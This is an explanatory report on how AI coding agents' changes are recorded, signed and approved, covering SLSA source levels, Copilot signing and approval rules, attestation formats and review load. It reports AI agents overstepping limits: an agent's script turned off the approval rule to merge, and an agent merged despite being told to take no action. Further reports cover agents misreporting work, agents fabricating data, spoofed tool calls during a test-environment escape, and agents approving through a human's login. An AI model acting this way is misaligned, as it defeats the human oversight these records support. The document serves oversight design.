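The owner field is the closest this format comes to the promise "I will answer for it". But the recording program fills in the field and signs the statement, and Ada may never see either. This machine attestation names her, but it is weaker than a promise she made herself. In the paper's example of a fully autonomous job, Ada is still the owner because the agent runs under her identity, although no person reviewed its work. In the example of an automated reviewer, the owner is a shared address, platform-agent-ops@myorg.com,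 so an investigator would know where to send questions but not which person has to answer them.

Ada is also the only reviewer in the first example, which describes the change before a colleague has seen it. A rule that only required a named reviewer would accept this. A company that wants a second person to check the change needs a rule that requires a reviewer other than the owner.

### Checking the record before a merge or release

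A separate program, the gate, decides whether the change may proceed. It checks that an authorised signer signed the statement, that the statement has the expected type, that its subject matches the commit the gate obtained itself, and that every log still matches its hash. It then applies the company's rules, such as a list of approved models. If the statement is missing or a check fails, the gate blocks the merge or release. On GitHub, the gate has to report a failure explicitly, because GitHub lets a change through if a required check reports "skipped" or "neutral".

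Some rules can't be checked by comparing fields. Deciding whether the agent followed the architecture guidelines, for example, requires reading the logs, and Kainan and Hershman suggest using another model to do this. That model would sign its own verdict, and the company could send doubtful cases to a person. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that such evaluators vary in accuracy but give no figures.

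JFrog has a commercial interest in this design because it sells the kind of registry the design needs. The paper doesn't report on the system in use, and its logs and statements are illustrations, so readers can't tell how often the gate would block legitimate work or miss a bad session. Patchwork, a small open-source tool, already implements the signing step. After each commit, it can produce a signed in-toto statement about the agent's session and attach it to the commit as a Git note. In version 0.6.9 this feature was off by default while the format was still being finalized.

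### Recording lines and requiring several approvals

Agentic Process Evidence connects sessions to a whole commit, so if Ada rewrote half of the limiter by hand, it wouldn't show which half. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the maker of an AI code editor, tracks authorship by line. Each record labels ranges of lines in a file as "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown", and it can include the model and a link to the conversation. To find out who wrote line 40, Ben would use Git's blame command to find the commit that last changed it, open the record for that commit and look for the range containing the line.

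Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), a short assessment, reports early interest from teams and notes that the blame command alone can't distinguish human changes from AI ones. The draft specification is still rough. Its schema accepts version numbers such as "1.0" but would reject the "0.1.0" in the draft's own examples, and Cursor leaves open how to handle rebases and merges.

These records are detailed labels rather than attestations, because the schema has no signature field. The smallest valid record can mark lines 1 to 50 of a file as AI-written without identifying a model, a conversation or even a commit. The link to the conversation has no accompanying hash, so the conversation's host could edit or delete it without a reader noticing. A team could fix this by citing the line records in a signed statement. Kainan and Hershman list line-level evidence among their plans.

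OpenFab, an experimental open-source project described by the TODO Group, covers more of the development process. It turns a written request into a specification with criteria that a program can check, writes the code, runs the checks and, if they pass, signs a record called an AI bill of materials. The record can move with the repository, so people can verify it offline or after the project moves to another hosting site.

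OpenFab also requires N-of-M approval, which means a set number of people from a larger group must agree, such as two of five maintainers. Nobody can merge their own change, so Ada couldn't be both the owner and the only reviewer. The approvals go into the evidence, whereas in Agentic Process Evidence the reviewer may be just a name supplied by the recording program.

### What the signature leaves open

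*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposed another signed format in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. The draft expired in August without becoming a standard. It acknowledges limits that apply to all such records. As with a signed commit, a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are true. It also can't reveal changes made before signing, and an agent that controls its own recording can omit events or invent them.

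Kainan and Hershman's example log shows how easily a signed log could contain an error. After the agent writes rate_limit.py, the log gives the file's hash as the SHA-256 hash of an empty file, which is surely a placeholder. But if a real log contained the same value, its signature and its own hash would still verify. Somebody would have to compare the log with the code to notice the mismatch.

Santos (2026), in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, built a system that records hashes of prompts and code changes on a public blockchain, for a modelled fee of less than half a cent each. Outsiders can then detect if the operator later rewrites, backdates or deletes an entry, but they still can't detect an entry that the operator made up before recording it.

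Keeping the signing key and the log store out of the agent's reach, as Kainan and Hershman recommend, makes it harder for the agent to fabricate records, but the log can still be incomplete. If Ada asks a chatbot in her browser for a refill formula and pastes in the answer, the recorder attached to her harness doesn't capture that conversation. Some AI companies also encrypt their models' reasoning, so an auditor can read it only with the company's help.

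Even recorded sessions can be hard to connect to the right commit. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) analysed 45 coding-agent sessions from April to October 2026 and found 24 pairs of linked sessions by tracing files from one session to another. The median gap before one session reused another's work was 8.8 days, and a rule that linked only sessions within ten minutes of each other found just 6 of the pairs. A recorder that cites only the latest session could therefore miss the one in which the agent made the important choice.

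*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), another individual draft for the IETF, would give the records to an independent custodian and check their sequence for gaps. This should help detect when an operator removes an awkward entry, but not when a session was never recorded, since that leaves no gap.

A complete log can still contain false statements by the agent. In Khan and K S's sessions, agents ticked off 322 to-do items after editing code. For 186 of them (57.8%), no test or other check had run between the edit and the tick, so the tick wasn't evidence that the work was correct, though it may have been. Of 3,548 file changes, 40 never succeeded, so a log of the agent's requests alone would show edits that hadn't happened. The sample is small, and Khan and K S, who work at Intel, used it to test their own system, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Kainan and Hershman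 cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026. It found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

*Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) presents a tool designed to avoid relying on the agent's own claims. It records the command that ran, whether the command succeeded, a hash of its output and, where possible, the number of tests. It treats the result as out of date once anyone changes the relevant code or anything that code depends on. A passing test of the rate limiter would expire if Ben altered the clock library it uses, even if nobody touched rate_limit.py. This record is better evidence than "all tests pass" in a transcript, but the tests may still be weak, and an agent that can read the signing key can forge the whole record.

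### One laboratory's experience

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Idaho National Laboratory kept session logs while developing TMAP8, an open-source program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials in fusion reactors. The team used agents to add two cases that compare the simulation with published experiments, and either committed the session logs or linked them in the pull request.

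In the second case, the researchers asked the agent to read measurements off a published graph. It ignored some points, made others up and expressed no doubt about the result, so they had to take the measurements by hand. An accurate transcript of that session would contain a confident report of false data, and a signature would prove only that the agent made the report.

Raw transcripts are long, so the project also wanted readable versions. The AI-written summaries "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making", which is what an investigator would be looking for. Agentic Process Evidence has an optional field for a prose summary, but its signature would not show whether the summary is accurate. A reader who needs to know why the agent did something should check the raw transcript.

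Bhave and colleagues suggest telling agents to preserve important decisions in their summaries. They also found that agents overlooked written instructions during long sessions. For anything required, such as saving the log, they prefer a Git hook, a script that runs automatically before each commit. A hook can check that a log exists but not whether a summary is faithful, and Git has an option to skip the hook.

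### Leaked secrets, privacy and storage

An agent's log records whatever the agent reads, including passwords. Khan and K S found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of their 45 sessions. These appeared in 1,326 records, but the 208 most convincing matches came from only five distinct tokens, so there were probably far fewer real secrets, though an intruder needs only one. Willison, a developer who likes to publish his transcripts, explains in *scan-for-secrets 0.1* (2026) that he built a scanner because he was "often paranoid" about revealing a key in them. The danger is greatest when a team commits logs to a public repository or, as in Santos's design, puts them in public storage and can't remove them.

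The logs can also contain customers' personal data and a minute-by-minute account of how Ada works. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping them for at least a year to satisfy common audit rules, but acknowledge that privacy principles favour deleting personal data promptly. Hashes make the conflict worse, because removing a customer's name from a log means the log no longer matches its signed hash.

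One remedy is to sign a record of the removal too, as *NovaFabric* (2026) proposes for sealed agent sessions. Slides for an IETF working group similarly describe removing a single entry that contains personal data and keeping the rest of the trace. If a company deletes the whole log, Kainan and Hershman's statement remains, so Ben could still learn which harness Ada used and who owned the change, but not what she had asked for.

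Logs also take up more storage as they accumulate. Bhave and colleagues propose keeping recent logs in full and simplifying older ones, but a simplified log wouldn't match the original hash either. Capping each log's size could lose a lot of data. In the transcripts that Khan and K S collected, 48.1% of the data lay beyond a limit of two mebibytes per session.

 

Khan and K S's own system keeps a ledger of events linked by hashes, much as Git links commits. The ledger leaves out prompts, commands and output. It took up a fifth as much space as the raw transcripts and contained no credential matches. It can show when an edit succeeded, but Ben couldn't use it to find out why the agent chose ten tokens a second.

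## Code review and the human approval

A session record can help someone investigate the rate limiter after it causes trouble. Ben's approval is supposed to prevent the trouble, because it means a second person looked at the change before it reached customers. On GitHub, an approval records which account approved which revision, and when. Companies show these records to auditors as evidence that two people agreed to each change, and SLSA has made two-person agreement a formal requirement.

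### SLSA's source levels

SLSA's build levels cover how a service turns a commit into a file. SLSA's *Source*, part of version 1.2 of the specification (November 2025), covers how the commit got into the project. It has four levels, and each adds to the requirements of the one below:

| Source level | What it requires | What users of the code gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project keeps its source in a version control system such as Git | They can identify the exact revision they use |
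| 2 | The hosting site preserves the history and issues a tamper-resistant statement about each new revision | Evidence of who made each change, when, and under which controls |
| 3 | The site continuously enforces the organisation's own rules, such as passing tests before a merge | Evidence that the rules applied to this revision |
| 4 | Two trusted persons agree to every change on a protected branch | Protection against one person slipping in malicious code |

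A trusted person is a human "authorized by the organization to propose and approve changes". A trusted robot is automation that the organisation has authorised to act in "explicitly defined contexts" and whose identity and codebase "cannot be unilaterally influenced".

At level 4, the two trusted persons can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Both must agree to the final version, so if the agent changes a line after Ben approves, he must approve again. The site must clearly show reviewers what the change would do. SLSA recommends that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code, but it doesn't require evidence that the reviewers read or understood it.

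The level 4 rule also applies regardless of who wrote the code. It counts the uploader as one of the two people, which made sense when uploaders had usually written the change themselves and so knew what was in it.

### Four ways to merge the rate limiter

Ada's team could handle the agent's change in several ways, and the level 4 rule treats them differently:

| Who submits | Who approves | Trusted persons on record | Does it meet level 4? |
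|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, from its own account | Ada | One | No |
| The agent, through Ada's login | Ben | Two | On the record, yes; in substance, only if Ada checked the change |
| Ada | A second AI | One | No |
| The agent, as a trusted robot | Nobody | None | Yes, by exception, if the agent fits the definition |

When the agent has its own account, Ada's approval isn't enough, even if she has read every line. She probably also wrote the prompt, so the same person would have requested and approved the change. The change would pass if Ben also approved it.

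If the agent uses Ada's login, the site sees Ada upload the change and Ben approve it. That result is sound if Ada read the code before the upload. If the agent pushed it while she was at lunch, only Ben agreed to the change, but the record looks the same. The rule therefore gives teams an incentive to let the agent borrow Ada's login, because each change then needs only one reviewer instead of the two it would need if the agent openly used its own account.

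A second AI can't supply the missing approval, however good it is at finding bugs, because a trusted person must be human. It can still comment, as can people the organisation hasn't authorised to approve changes. If the second AI approves through Ben's account, the change formally passes even though no human has looked at it. Level 4 also depends on the two accounts belonging to two real people, which an attacker with a false identity could exploit.

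Only the robot exception openly removes the need for a second person. SLSA lets an organisation give a trusted robot a "perpetual exception" to a policy, so the robot can merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. SLSA's examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the libraries a project uses.

### Can a prompted agent be a trusted robot?

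Read literally, the definition perhaps allows an agent to qualify. It mentions the robot's identity and codebase, and an agent's codebase is arguably its harness, configuration and model. If the shop's platform team controls all of these and nobody can change them alone, Ada's prompt would be an input, just as a new library release is an input to Dependabot.

But that reading defeats the purpose of level 4, which is to stop one person from changing the source alone. A prompt determines what a coding agent writes, much as source code determines what an ordinary program does. If Ada can tell an exempt agent to put a back door in rate_limit.py, and the agent can merge the result, she has changed the source without anyone else's agreement. A stranger might do the same by hiding an instruction in a page the agent reads.

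Outsiders can influence Dependabot too, because they write the libraries it updates. However, Dependabot only proposes a different version of a library the project already chose, and it doesn't write new features on request.

An agent could come close to this if the team restricted it heavily. The team could keep its instructions in a file that takes two people to change, run it on a schedule instead of at one person's request, limit the files it can edit, and keep it away from text written by outsiders. That might work for regenerating documentation. The agent that Ada chats with all day doesn't work this way, and it can't satisfy the definition on any reading that respects the definition's purpose.

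SLSA's definition of a trusted robot doesn't mention prompts, so an organisation that reads it literally could still declare its coding agent a trusted robot and claim to meet level 4. A cautious customer should ask which robots have exceptions and who can instruct them.

### What GitHub counts as an approval

If Ada asks Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, to write the limiter and the repository requires approvals, her approval doesn't count and another reviewer has to approve, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* says this "ensures an independent review before merge". GitHub in effect treats Ada as the author because she requested the work.

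This is a sensible rule, though it can fall short of level 4. Many projects require only one approval, so Ben's approval alone could let the change in. Ada asked for a rate limiter, but she need not have seen or agreed to the final code. Because her approval doesn't count, a project that wanted two approvals on record would have to require them from Ben and a third colleague.

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that Copilot's reviewer can also submit an approval that counts towards the required number. The feature is in preview and off by default. Administrators can control it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and limit it to certain files. The shop could, for instance, let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but not to its payment code. New commits cancel Copilot's approval just as they cancel a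 person's. Even where approvals are off, each Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the change is ready to approve, which Ben will see when he makes his own decision.

A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to changes submitted by bots, including its own coding agent. According to GitHub's settings guide, that agent already gets a "second opinion" from Copilot's reviewer by default before it finishes a task. The September announcement mentions no exception for code that Copilot wrote. It therefore seems that an administrator who enabled everything could have one Copilot product write the limiter and another approve it, while Ada's own approval still wouldn't count. The change would satisfy the repository's rule but not SLSA's.

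These rules also rely on the site detecting that an agent was involved. If a different agent opens a pull request through Ada's login, GitHub records Ada as the author and won't count her approval, which happens to be the right result. But the agent can also use her login to approve Ben's change, and GitHub will record the approval as Ada's.

### A perfect record with 71 doubtful approvals

This happened routinely at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds software for analysing loans. Manji, the company's technical lead, describes the practice in *Who Approved This?* (2026). The three-person engineering team was preparing for an audit under SOC 2, a widely used standard for security controls, because clients wanted evidence that it protected their documents. Manji ran many sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code in parallel, mostly through one personal GitHub account. One session reviewed colleagues'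 pull requests and submitted approvals from that account.

Manji studied all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026 and compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. In the last two weeks, from 3 October, the team enforced its approval rule without interruption, and 263 changes reached the main branch, not counting automatic library updates. All 263 had an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing test run, both on the exact revision merged.

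| Account whose approval the merge relied on | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The lead's account, used by agents | 185 |
| An engineer's | An engineer's account | 7 |
| Only the lead's, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account, with signs of an agent | 57 |
| Only the lead's, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account, with no such signs | 14 |

For 71 merges (27%), the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted in the lead's name. An agent had also built the change in 57 of these. An auditor reading GitHub's records would see two people agreeing each time.

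Some of the 71 changes went in on a human decision, which Manji made and told a session to pass on. Manji left other decisions to the sessions but kept no record of which were which. Nobody can now work it out, because the transcripts show only that an agent issued the command, and GitHub shows only the account.

The other 192 approvals aren't certain evidence that a human read the changes either. One of the two engineers uses agents to read the changed lines, run the tests and draft the review, then checks the agents' findings and the review text before it goes out under the engineer's own name. The engineer reported reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line". This is a real human check, but it covers what the agents found, so a problem they all missed could easily get through.

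The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure before merging. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged with the figure unfixed. A formal request for changes would have blocked the merges.

The agents could also use their borrowed login to switch off the approval rule. On 29 September, before the strict period began, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Under SLSA's level 3, even a gap that short would break the continuity of the control, and the project would have to start counting again from a later revision. An agent had also once merged two pull requests after being explicitly told to do research and take no action, which shows that a written instruction is no substitute for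 withholding the permission.

Manji recommends giving agents separate accounts and configuring GitHub so that only approvals from listed people satisfy the rule. Bashi AI had done neither three days after the study ended. The evidence comes from one small company, as described by the person who directed the agents and managed the engineers who answered the survey. The company's merge rates may not apply elsewhere, but the case shows that a flawless approval record can exist without anyone knowing whether a person made the decisions.

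### How often people review agents' changes

Public projects offer much larger samples, but researchers can see only the reviews that were recorded. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.38% had no recorded review, 22.7% had been reviewed only by AI agents, and 15.9% had visible human participation in the review.

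The same researchers found, however, that in repositories with both agent and human pull requests, people visibly took part in reviewing similar shares of each, 30.1% of 9,616 agent pull requests and 30.8% of 5,574 human ones. Much of the missing review therefore seems to reflect how projects normally work. Maintainers may also read a change and merge it without commenting, and Duma and colleagues had to count those cases as unreviewed.

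People's role in reviews differed more. Among pull requests that received any review, 25.21% of those by humans were reviewed only by humans, compared with 8.08% of those by agents. Instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failing check, made up 25.92% of human comments on agents' changes, compared with 1.63% on people's changes. Someone who tells an agent to rerun the tests has taken part in the review but hasn't necessarily judged the code. Even the remaining comments, which the researchers classed as human review, included some as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

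Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged pull requests that agents had written in popular repositories, excluding those that only bots had reviewed. In 288 of them (79.1%), they saw neither feedback followed by a revision nor a correction by the reviewer. Reviewers had visibly changed 56 (15.4%), half through feedback and half by adding their own commits. The rest were unclear.

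Reviewers intervened in 29 of 49 merged changes by Copilot but only 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Peralta and colleagues suspect that this difference partly reflects the projects that use each tool. The changes reviewers asked for usually concerned missing tests, test settings or local conventions rather than what the code did. A merge without correction could mean that the code was good or that nobody reviewed it carefully, and the Git history doesn't show which.

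AI reviewers don't appear to have replaced people as completely as their makers suggest. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) tests an industry claim that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments once AI review is enabled. Across 3,109 pull requests, projects merged 45.20% of those that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68.37% of those that only people had reviewed. Contributors also abandoned the AI-reviewed ones more often. The AI reviews may not have caused these differences, since maintainers may spend their own time on changes they already want. But in 60.2% of the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that were closed, useful signal made up 30% or less of the review.

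### What reviewers catch

An approval would mean more if researchers knew how often human reviewers find serious faults in agents' code, but there is little evidence on this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists reviewer fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily) among the questions that need controlled studies.

Some experiments do address parts of the question. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports one in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of a language model's review. The model's review drew their attention to different places and helped them find more minor problems, but they did not find more of the serious ones, finish sooner or feel more confident. If Ben reads Copilot's comments before he opens the limiter, he may spend his time on variable names and miss the back door, as he would have without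 the comments.

A label saying that AI helped may not make reviewers more careful. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code. One had four planted bugs, two had two each, and one had none. The researchers randomly chose whether to disclose that the author had used AI and whether to list the author as "Level 1" or "Principal", a very senior rank. The author's rank biased the ratings, but the AI label did not.

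That experiment measured ratings, so we can't infer from it how many bugs the label would have helped people find. But it does add a reason to worry about agents using people's logins. When an agent submits code as Ada, reviewers see her rank, and those who respond to rank will be responding to experience that she may never have applied to the code.

AI reviewers are easier to test because researchers can run them repeatedly on the same bug. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports several small experiments with five Python functions, each containing one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook errors in every run, including a loop that stopped at the wrong point and a leap-year calculation that mishandled centuries.

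The results were much worse for bugs that a reviewer could recognise only by knowing the subject. Detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug. One function used the wrong method to calculate an interest rate between two known points, and in all five runs the AI reported a different problem and declared the implementation correct. In a further experiment, four models from three families reviewed five such bugs, for 100 reviews in total, and detection again ranged from 0% to 100%.

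A second AI asked to approve the first one's token bucket would probably notice an off-by-one error in the refill loop. But it couldn't know that the shop's own warehouse sends thousands of requests each night unless somebody had written that down. A model from another company might catch some errors that the first model missed, but it would also lack this fact. Ben might know it, which is the best practical argument for asking him, though he would have to think of it while reading the code.

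The engineers at Bashi AI drew a similar distinction. One said that reviews mattered when they tested a claim against real data, and added little when they repeated what the automatic tests already showed. On one agent-built change, the engineer ran a test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed "green by luck" in the automatic check. The other engineer found reviewing useful when it involved trying unusual input values, and less useful when it involved only reading the changed lines, "like a model would". An approval doesn't record which kind of review took place.

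### Two hundred changes a day

Suppose the shop's agents submit 200 changes a day and each deserves 15 minutes of a person's time:

200 × 15 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours

If a shop's agents submit 200 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews take 50 hours a day. That is full-time work for more than six people, or two hours a day for 25. If the agents submit from their own accounts and the shop wants to meet SLSA's level 4, two people have to review each change, and the total rises to 100 hours a day. One person approving all 200 changes in an eight-hour day would have 2.4 minutes for each.

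Fifteen minutes may also be too little. Manji describes a fairly typical agent-built pull request at Bashi AI that changed 922 lines. Ben would have to read a line every second to finish it in 15 minutes. At 2.4 minutes per change, he would have to read more than six lines a second, so he would be approving something like the description or the test results rather than the code.

Salesforce found that reviewing file by file stopped working under this load. AI-generated changes often spread across the program's logic, settings, tests and screens, so reviewers had to guess each change's purpose from fragments. As changes grew, reviewers spent more of their time moving between files and less thinking about what the program would do. Combining the 200 changes into 50 larger ones would therefore save fewer hours than the arithmetic suggests.

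Real teams report fewer than 200 changes a day, but their rates are already demanding. At Bashi AI, the median across engineers' accounts was 6.5 approvals a day, counting only days with at least one approval. At that pace, 200 changes would occupy about 31 reviewers, although the comparison is rough because the engineers also wrote code and had agents to help them review. At Honeycomb, which makes tools for monitoring software, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI came to write most of the company's new code. Reviewing 74 merges at 15 minutes each would take 18.5 hours. Honeycomb's incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes, which suggests that each change remained about as risky as before. Customers still experience more incidents overall, and Honeycomb now concentrates on making each failure easy to contain.

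Manji cites a much larger number for Anthropic, more than 30,000 merged changes a day. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes would take 7,500 hours, the full working day of nearly 940 people. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton says that human engineers there set the direction and own "final approval", while Claude has become the main author and reviewer of the code.

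Reports differ on what that approval involves. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, reports that Anthropic's engineers must understand every line an agent writes, at least "for now", so that they can respond quickly to an incident. Manji, citing a company post from October 2026, writes that engineers review the intent of a change and not every line. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the "for now" requirement has already ended. Reviewing intent is a reasonable use of engineers' limited time if automatic checks cover the rest, but saying that an engineer reviewed the intent is a different claim from "I read it and approve", and a customer would want to know which one a company is making.

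Some of the load produces no new information. Because the final revision must be approved, reviewers have to approve again whenever a branch changes. During the last weeks of the Bashi AI study, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals for this reason, affecting about a quarter of the pull requests. In 29 cases the only new commit brought the branch up to date with the main line. One engineer called re-approving an unchanged set of lines "close to zero effort". The rule closes a loophole, since an agent could otherwise add code after the approval, but it also trains people to click without reading. A site could reduce repeat approvals by cancelling an approval only when the changed lines differ.

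A team with more changes than reviewing hours can ask people to read only the riskiest ones. If Ada's shop sent one change in ten to a person, 200 changes would need five hours of review instead of 50, but the shop would have to say openly that nobody had reviewed the other 180. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing human approval with a structured sign-off by agents. If a company keeps a compulsory approval that nobody has time to give properly, its records will overstate how much review took place, whether or not it is fair to blame the reviewers for what they miss.

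### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site suffered several serious outages. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* soon reported, citing the Financial Times, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. An internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds, also citing the Financial Times, that someone deleted the document's reference to generative AI before the meeting it was prepared for.

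Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI are false. It also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

According to a separate NDTV report, which relays Business Insider's reading of internal documents, Amazon set a broader rule as part of a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers working on these systems had to get each change reviewed by two people, document it in an approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces the company's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction" and said it was temporary.

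The reset is compatible with Amazon's denial, because a rule for everyone who changes an important system doesn't single out engineers who use AI, even if AI-assisted changes helped to prompt it. A rule for everyone is also easier to enforce, since a rule only for AI-assisted code would require the company to identify that code. Requiring two reviewers besides the submitter would meet SLSA's two-person rule whether the submitter was an engineer or an agent, provided that both reviewers were authorised people acting for themselves.

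It is less clear that another approval would have prevented the outages. NDTV reports that the larger one, on 5 March, led to 6.3 million lost orders and followed a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon already had a process for that change, so the urgent need was to make it impossible to skip. An earlier incident on 2 March caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon partly blamed its AI assistant, Q, in the internal documents.

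That was probably the incident in which, by Amazon's account, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. To catch the mistake, a reviewer looking only at the engineer's change would have had to know that the wiki was wrong. A senior colleague might well have known, which is a good reason to ask for a senior reviewer, but a second AI reading the same wiki probably wouldn't have. Amazon attributes the damage to systems that let one user's error spread too far, a problem that neither reviewer could have fixed by approving or rejecting a single change.

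Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had faced a similar dispute a few weeks earlier. A senior employee told the Financial Times, as quoted in The Stack, that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem "without intervention", and that the resulting outages were small but foreseeable. AWS denied that the agent had caused an outage but added safeguards. Treadwell planned to develop more lasting protections for the shopping site, some based on fixed rules and some on AI agents, while the temporary rules were in force.

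## Agents that hold their own keys

At Bashi AI, agents worked through people's accounts, so nobody could tell which approvals came from people. Manji responded by giving the agents their own accounts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives companies similar advice in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, which argues that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. But in *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, secret strings that let any program holding them use a service.

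With separate credentials, Ben could find out which agent changed the rate limiter, but he would still need to know who is responsible for that agent.

### Four ways to give an agent access

The shop could let Ada's agent make and push commits in any of these ways:

| Arrangement | Who appears in the record | Who can cut off access | What a thief could reach | Whom an investigator can question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
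| The agent borrows Ada's key and login | Ada | Ada or her employer, but she loses access too | Everything Ada can reach, until somebody notices | Ada, who may know nothing about the change |
| A platform runs the agent and signs for it | The platform's agent, and perhaps whoever gave it the task | The project's administrators or the platform | From one session, whatever the platform lets the agent touch; with the platform's signing key, false signatures for any customer's agent | Whoever gave it the task; the platform, about its own systems |
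| The agent gets its own short-lived identity | One running copy of the agent | The service that issues the identity | Whatever that agent may do, until the credential expires | The team that runs the agent, if a register names it |
| The agent carries a delegation from Ada | The agent and Ada | Ada or her employer, while her own account keeps working | Only what Ada delegated, until it expires | Ada, about the task; the team that runs the agent, about its setup |

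Letting an agent use Ada's credentials is convenient, but the record then doesn't show which of them acted. Ada can be blamed for something the agent broke, and she can blame the agent for something she broke on purpose. Security specialists call the missing property non-repudiation, which means that people can't plausibly deny what they did. NIST warns that agents undermine it when they run commands under a user's account.

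An agent with its own identity can get a new credential for each job. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, works a little like Sigstore. An issuing service checks the program requesting a certificate and gives it one that soon expires. A stolen long-lived key would keep working until somebody noticed the theft. If a thief copies a one-hour certificate after 50 minutes, they have ten minutes to use it, though the TanStack attack showed that ten minutes can be enough.

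The shop can also keep the credentials away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a research survey, describes systems in which a custodian program holds them. The agent sends the custodian a request, and the custodian checks it against the agent's permissions before carrying it out. An agent using the unlocked SSH key on Ada's laptop faces no such check.

### Copilot gets a signature

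GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is an example of a platform signing for an agent. It works in an environment on GitHub's side that, according to GitHub's *Application card*, disappears when the session ends. Since April 2026 the agent has signed every commit it makes, and GitHub marks them "Verified". GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* says the badge gives users confidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it.

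Before April, a repository that required signed commits couldn't use Copilot's agent, though an agent on Ada's laptop could satisfy the rule with her key. To use Copilot's code, somebody had to turn the rule off or put the code into a commit with a valid signature, which at least gave that person an occasion to read it.

The rule now accepts Copilot's commits and is better at exposing forgeries. A missing badge used to prove little, because Copilot's real commits had none either, but an unsigned commit in Copilot's name should now raise suspicion. However, a project that turned the rule on years ago and hasn't changed its settings since may have lost a barrier it was relying on. It now has to disable the agent to keep it out, or require an approval to have a person read the agent's code.

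GitHub also limits what the agent can do. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that it can push only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/" and ignores comments from people without write access to the repository. These limits reduce the damage a hijacked session could do. The signature doesn't help with hijacking, because a commit the agent makes under a hostile instruction is still the agent's.

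Each Copilot commit also lists the developer who assigned the task as a co-author. If Ada asked for the rate limiter, Ben would find her name there. This co-author line is more reliable than most because GitHub records which account made the request, and its signature covers the commit message. But the line shows only that Ada asked for the code. GitHub's signature confirms where the commit came from, while the application card makes users like Ada responsible for reviewing and validating the agent's output.

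GitHub says in its guidance for large companies that agents already rank among the top contributors by number of pull requests in many organisations. A co-author line on each of those changes gives an investigator somewhere to start, but it is less useful if one developer assigns fifty tasks a day and doesn't remember them.

### One delegated commit

Copilot's arrangement depends on GitHub. Morrison wants a record that works on any hosting site. Under his draft scheme for trailers, which is not an IETF standard, the end of Ada's commit message might look like this, with invented values:

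```
Acted-By: ~ada
Executed-By: ~myorg-coder.bot
Drafted-With: ~example-model-1
Identity-Signature: ed25519:pX3vQk...
Identity-Key-Id: did:alter:~ada#key-2
```

Acted-By names the responsible person or organisation, Executed-By the agent working under delegated authority, and Drafted-With the model. Each name beginning with "~" points to an entry in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, where Ada publishes her public key. A program that verifies the commit has to do the following:

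1. It reads the trailers from the last block of the message and ignores any that appear elsewhere.
2. It looks up each name and rejects the commit if one is in the wrong place, such as a model listed under Acted-By.
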